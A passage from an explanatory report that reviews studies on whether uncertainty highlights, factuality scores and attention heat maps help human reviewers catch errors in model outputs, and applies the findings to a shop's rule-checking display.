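In the repair shop, only one reply in 200 breaks the rule. If its readers behaved like these participants, shading would raise their overall accuracy from about 83% to 88%, because they would accept more of the good replies. But they would catch 43% of the violations instead of 48%. The shop should therefore measure the share of violations its readers catch as well as their overall accuracy.

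Villavicencio and colleagues also tested a single uncertainty score for the whole answer and a diagram with a score for each reasoning step. Neither changed agreement significantly. People who saw the diagram searched the web less often than people who saw no uncertainty information, and they clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56%. The researchers suggest that people treated the diagram as a replacement for outside checks. Since each display used a different scoring method and layout, the study can't show that the level of detail alone caused these differences.

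Highlights can make people less likely to agree with a model, even when it is right. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson had 400 people answer logic questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers tested three ways to make people more careful, including highlights on uncertain tokens. In general, the methods reduced reliance on both bad and good advice. Highlighting had the smallest effect on reliance and worsened people's impressions of the advice. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an earlier study with the same tradeoff, in which highlights on uncertain passages reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers.

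Some participants in these studies had committed to an answer before seeing the model's and others had not, which may explain some of the disagreement. The tasks also differed, so we can't predict from these results whether highlights would make the shop's readers more trusting or more suspicious.

People can rate a score display more favourably than their behaviour with it warrants. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people trusted a model more and found its answers easier to check when colours showed each phrase's factuality score. These ratings are useful for judging a product's appeal, but they don't measure how well people spot errors.

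### Errors in unmarked text

Readers may take unmarked text to be correct. Several of the programmers in the Codex study said they had done this. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring stretches of text, warns that the method's highlights could lead readers to make the same assumption. The risk is greatest when a model consistently makes the same false claim, because the method then reports low uncertainty.

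Psychologists call it an error of omission when someone misses a problem that an automated aid didn't flag, and an error of commission when someone follows the aid's wrong advice. To measure errors of omission, researchers need text with mistakes at known locations, some inside the highlights and some outside.

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, planted 13 serious errors, including wrong numbers, wrong names and a missing "not", in machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. Twenty-four professional translators then corrected the texts. A quarter saw no highlights. The others saw possible errors highlighted based on the translation model's uncertainty, a separate trained detector, or other translators' earlier edits.

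Translators without highlights corrected 44% of the planted errors. With highlights, they corrected 60% to 63%, depending on the method. This is better evidence of improved accuracy than the other studies provide, though the 13 errors are few. The uncertainty highlights covered all 13 errors in both languages, yet translators who saw them still left 40% uncorrected. Pointing at the right word doesn't guarantee that a reader will recognise what is wrong with it. (The perfect coverage may also flatter the method. A model is likely to be uncertain about words that someone else inserted, and less so about mistakes of its own.)

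The trained detector missed some of the errors, so its results allow a rough comparison between marked and unmarked ones. These averages come from the correction rates that Sarti and colleagues list for each error:

| Planted errors | Corrected without highlights | Corrected with the detector's highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Six that the detector marked in both languages | 61% | 78% |
| Three that it marked in neither | 39% | 36% |

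The gain appears only for errors the detector marked. The average for the three unmarked errors hides large differences between them. All six translators without highlights corrected one of these errors, but only three of the six with the detector's highlights did. Translators with highlights corrected the other two more often. Three errors and six translators per group are far too few to establish whether highlights make people overlook unmarked text.

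In the Codex study, programmers with edit highlights left 87% of the unmarked tokens unchanged. Programmers without highlights also left about 87% of those tokens unchanged, by a rough estimate from the published averages. This suggests that the highlights didn't discourage edits to unmarked tokens, but these figures don't measure whether programmers missed errors there.

A highlight also can't mark something that isn't there. One of the Codex programs lacked code for a special case, and some programmers in every condition submitted it without adding that code. If the shop had a rule that every reply must mention the guarantee, a reply that left it out would contain no offending token to highlight.

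Highlights didn't make the translators consistently faster. Among those who worked with highlights, two thirds were slower on biomedical texts than they later were without them, and two thirds were faster on social media posts. Most also said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, despite the higher correction rates. So asking the shop's readers whether a display works would be a poor substitute for testing it.

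### Heat maps and the attention column

*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) makes the most direct claim about readers and attention, but its study concerns image models. Akula and Zhu showed 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool how VGG-16, an image classifier, identified bird species. One group saw only the images and predictions. Five groups also saw heat maps of the image regions that mattered to the prediction, made by a different method for each group. Three other groups saw other kinds of explanation, such as how important a concept like stripes was, or what change to the image would have changed the prediction.

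The participants then had to predict when the model would be right. Justified positive trust is the share of the model's correct predictions that a participant expected to be correct. Justified negative trust is the share of its wrong predictions that the participant expected to be wrong. The measure of reliance is proportional to their sum. Someone who ignores the images and expects success in a fraction $p$ of cases will on average score

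$$p + (1-p) = 1$$

whatever $p$ is. Blind trust and blind suspicion therefore earn the same score, and only telling good predictions from bad ones raises it.

The groups with heat maps didn't differ significantly from the group without explanations on trust or reliance. The groups that saw concepts or altered images scored higher than the heat-map groups. They also rated their explanations more useful, at 7.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 1.5 to 2.1 for the heat maps.

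This is weak evidence about the attention column in a trace. VGG-16 has no attention heads, and Akula and Zhu use "attention" for heat maps from attribution methods. One of these is layer-wise relevance propagation, the type of method that critics of attention recommend instead. If the result carries over to text, it counts against heat maps in general and doesn't favour attribution maps over attention maps. Each group had only about 20 people, and the paper gives no trust or reliance values for the comparison, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

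The task people are given also matters. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies with image heat maps, cautions that predicting what a model will do and deciding whether an answer is acceptable can produce different outcomes. A non-exhaustive search found no comparable experiment with attention maps from a model that writes text.

### Choosing a display for reviewers

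Programmers in the Codex study almost unanimously rejected exact probabilities beside the code, which they found hard to interpret. They also disliked a single score for the whole program. Many preferred shading in several strengths, but the study didn't test whether shading helps people find more errors than numbers do. Still, two or three shades are a reasonable default for the shop, with the exact score of 0.94 available in the full record. Printing "94% likely to break the rule" would also be misleading unless the shop has checked the scorer's calibration.

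The display shouldn't show an attention map by default. No study covered here found that one helps readers judge text, and the map at "90" is consistent with explanations that call for opposite repairs. An engineer investigating a failure may still want the map. But if they have already replayed the reply with a neutral sentence in place of the rule, the resulting change in the probability of a price would be more informative. That comparison is also closer to the altered-image explanations that worked better in the bird study, though nobody in that study tested it on text.

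Wording can affect how people respond to a warning. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which answers that began "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers more than answers that mentioned uncertainty impersonally. That experiment varied the answers themselves, so it can't settle what the label on a highlight should be. Programmers did ask what the highlights meant and what had caused them. The shop could use this label:

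> Shaded words raised the rule checker's score. They may be fine, and unshaded words may still break the rule, so it helps to read the whole reply.

It avoids calling unshaded text "safe" or "checked", as *SpanUQ* advises. For rules that require something to be present, the shop could add a margin note, much as Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest for missing code.

Whether people see the shading before or after they judge a reply may also matter. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before seeing it. The shop's reviewers could read the reply and record a verdict, then turn on the shading and revise the verdict if necessary. This would take longer, so it would work better for a sample of replies than for all of them.

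The shop's reviewers may also behave differently from paid volunteers answering medical questions in a short online study. The 2025 review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found weaker evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever an automated aid suggests, among experts doing tasks from their own work.

The shop could borrow the method of planting errors to test its reviewers. It could mix replies that name a price into an ordinary batch, shading the price in half of them and only harmless words in the rest. A second group of reviewers would get the same batch without shading. If the reviewers who saw shading missed more of the unshaded prices than the second group missed in the same replies, the display would be causing errors of omission.
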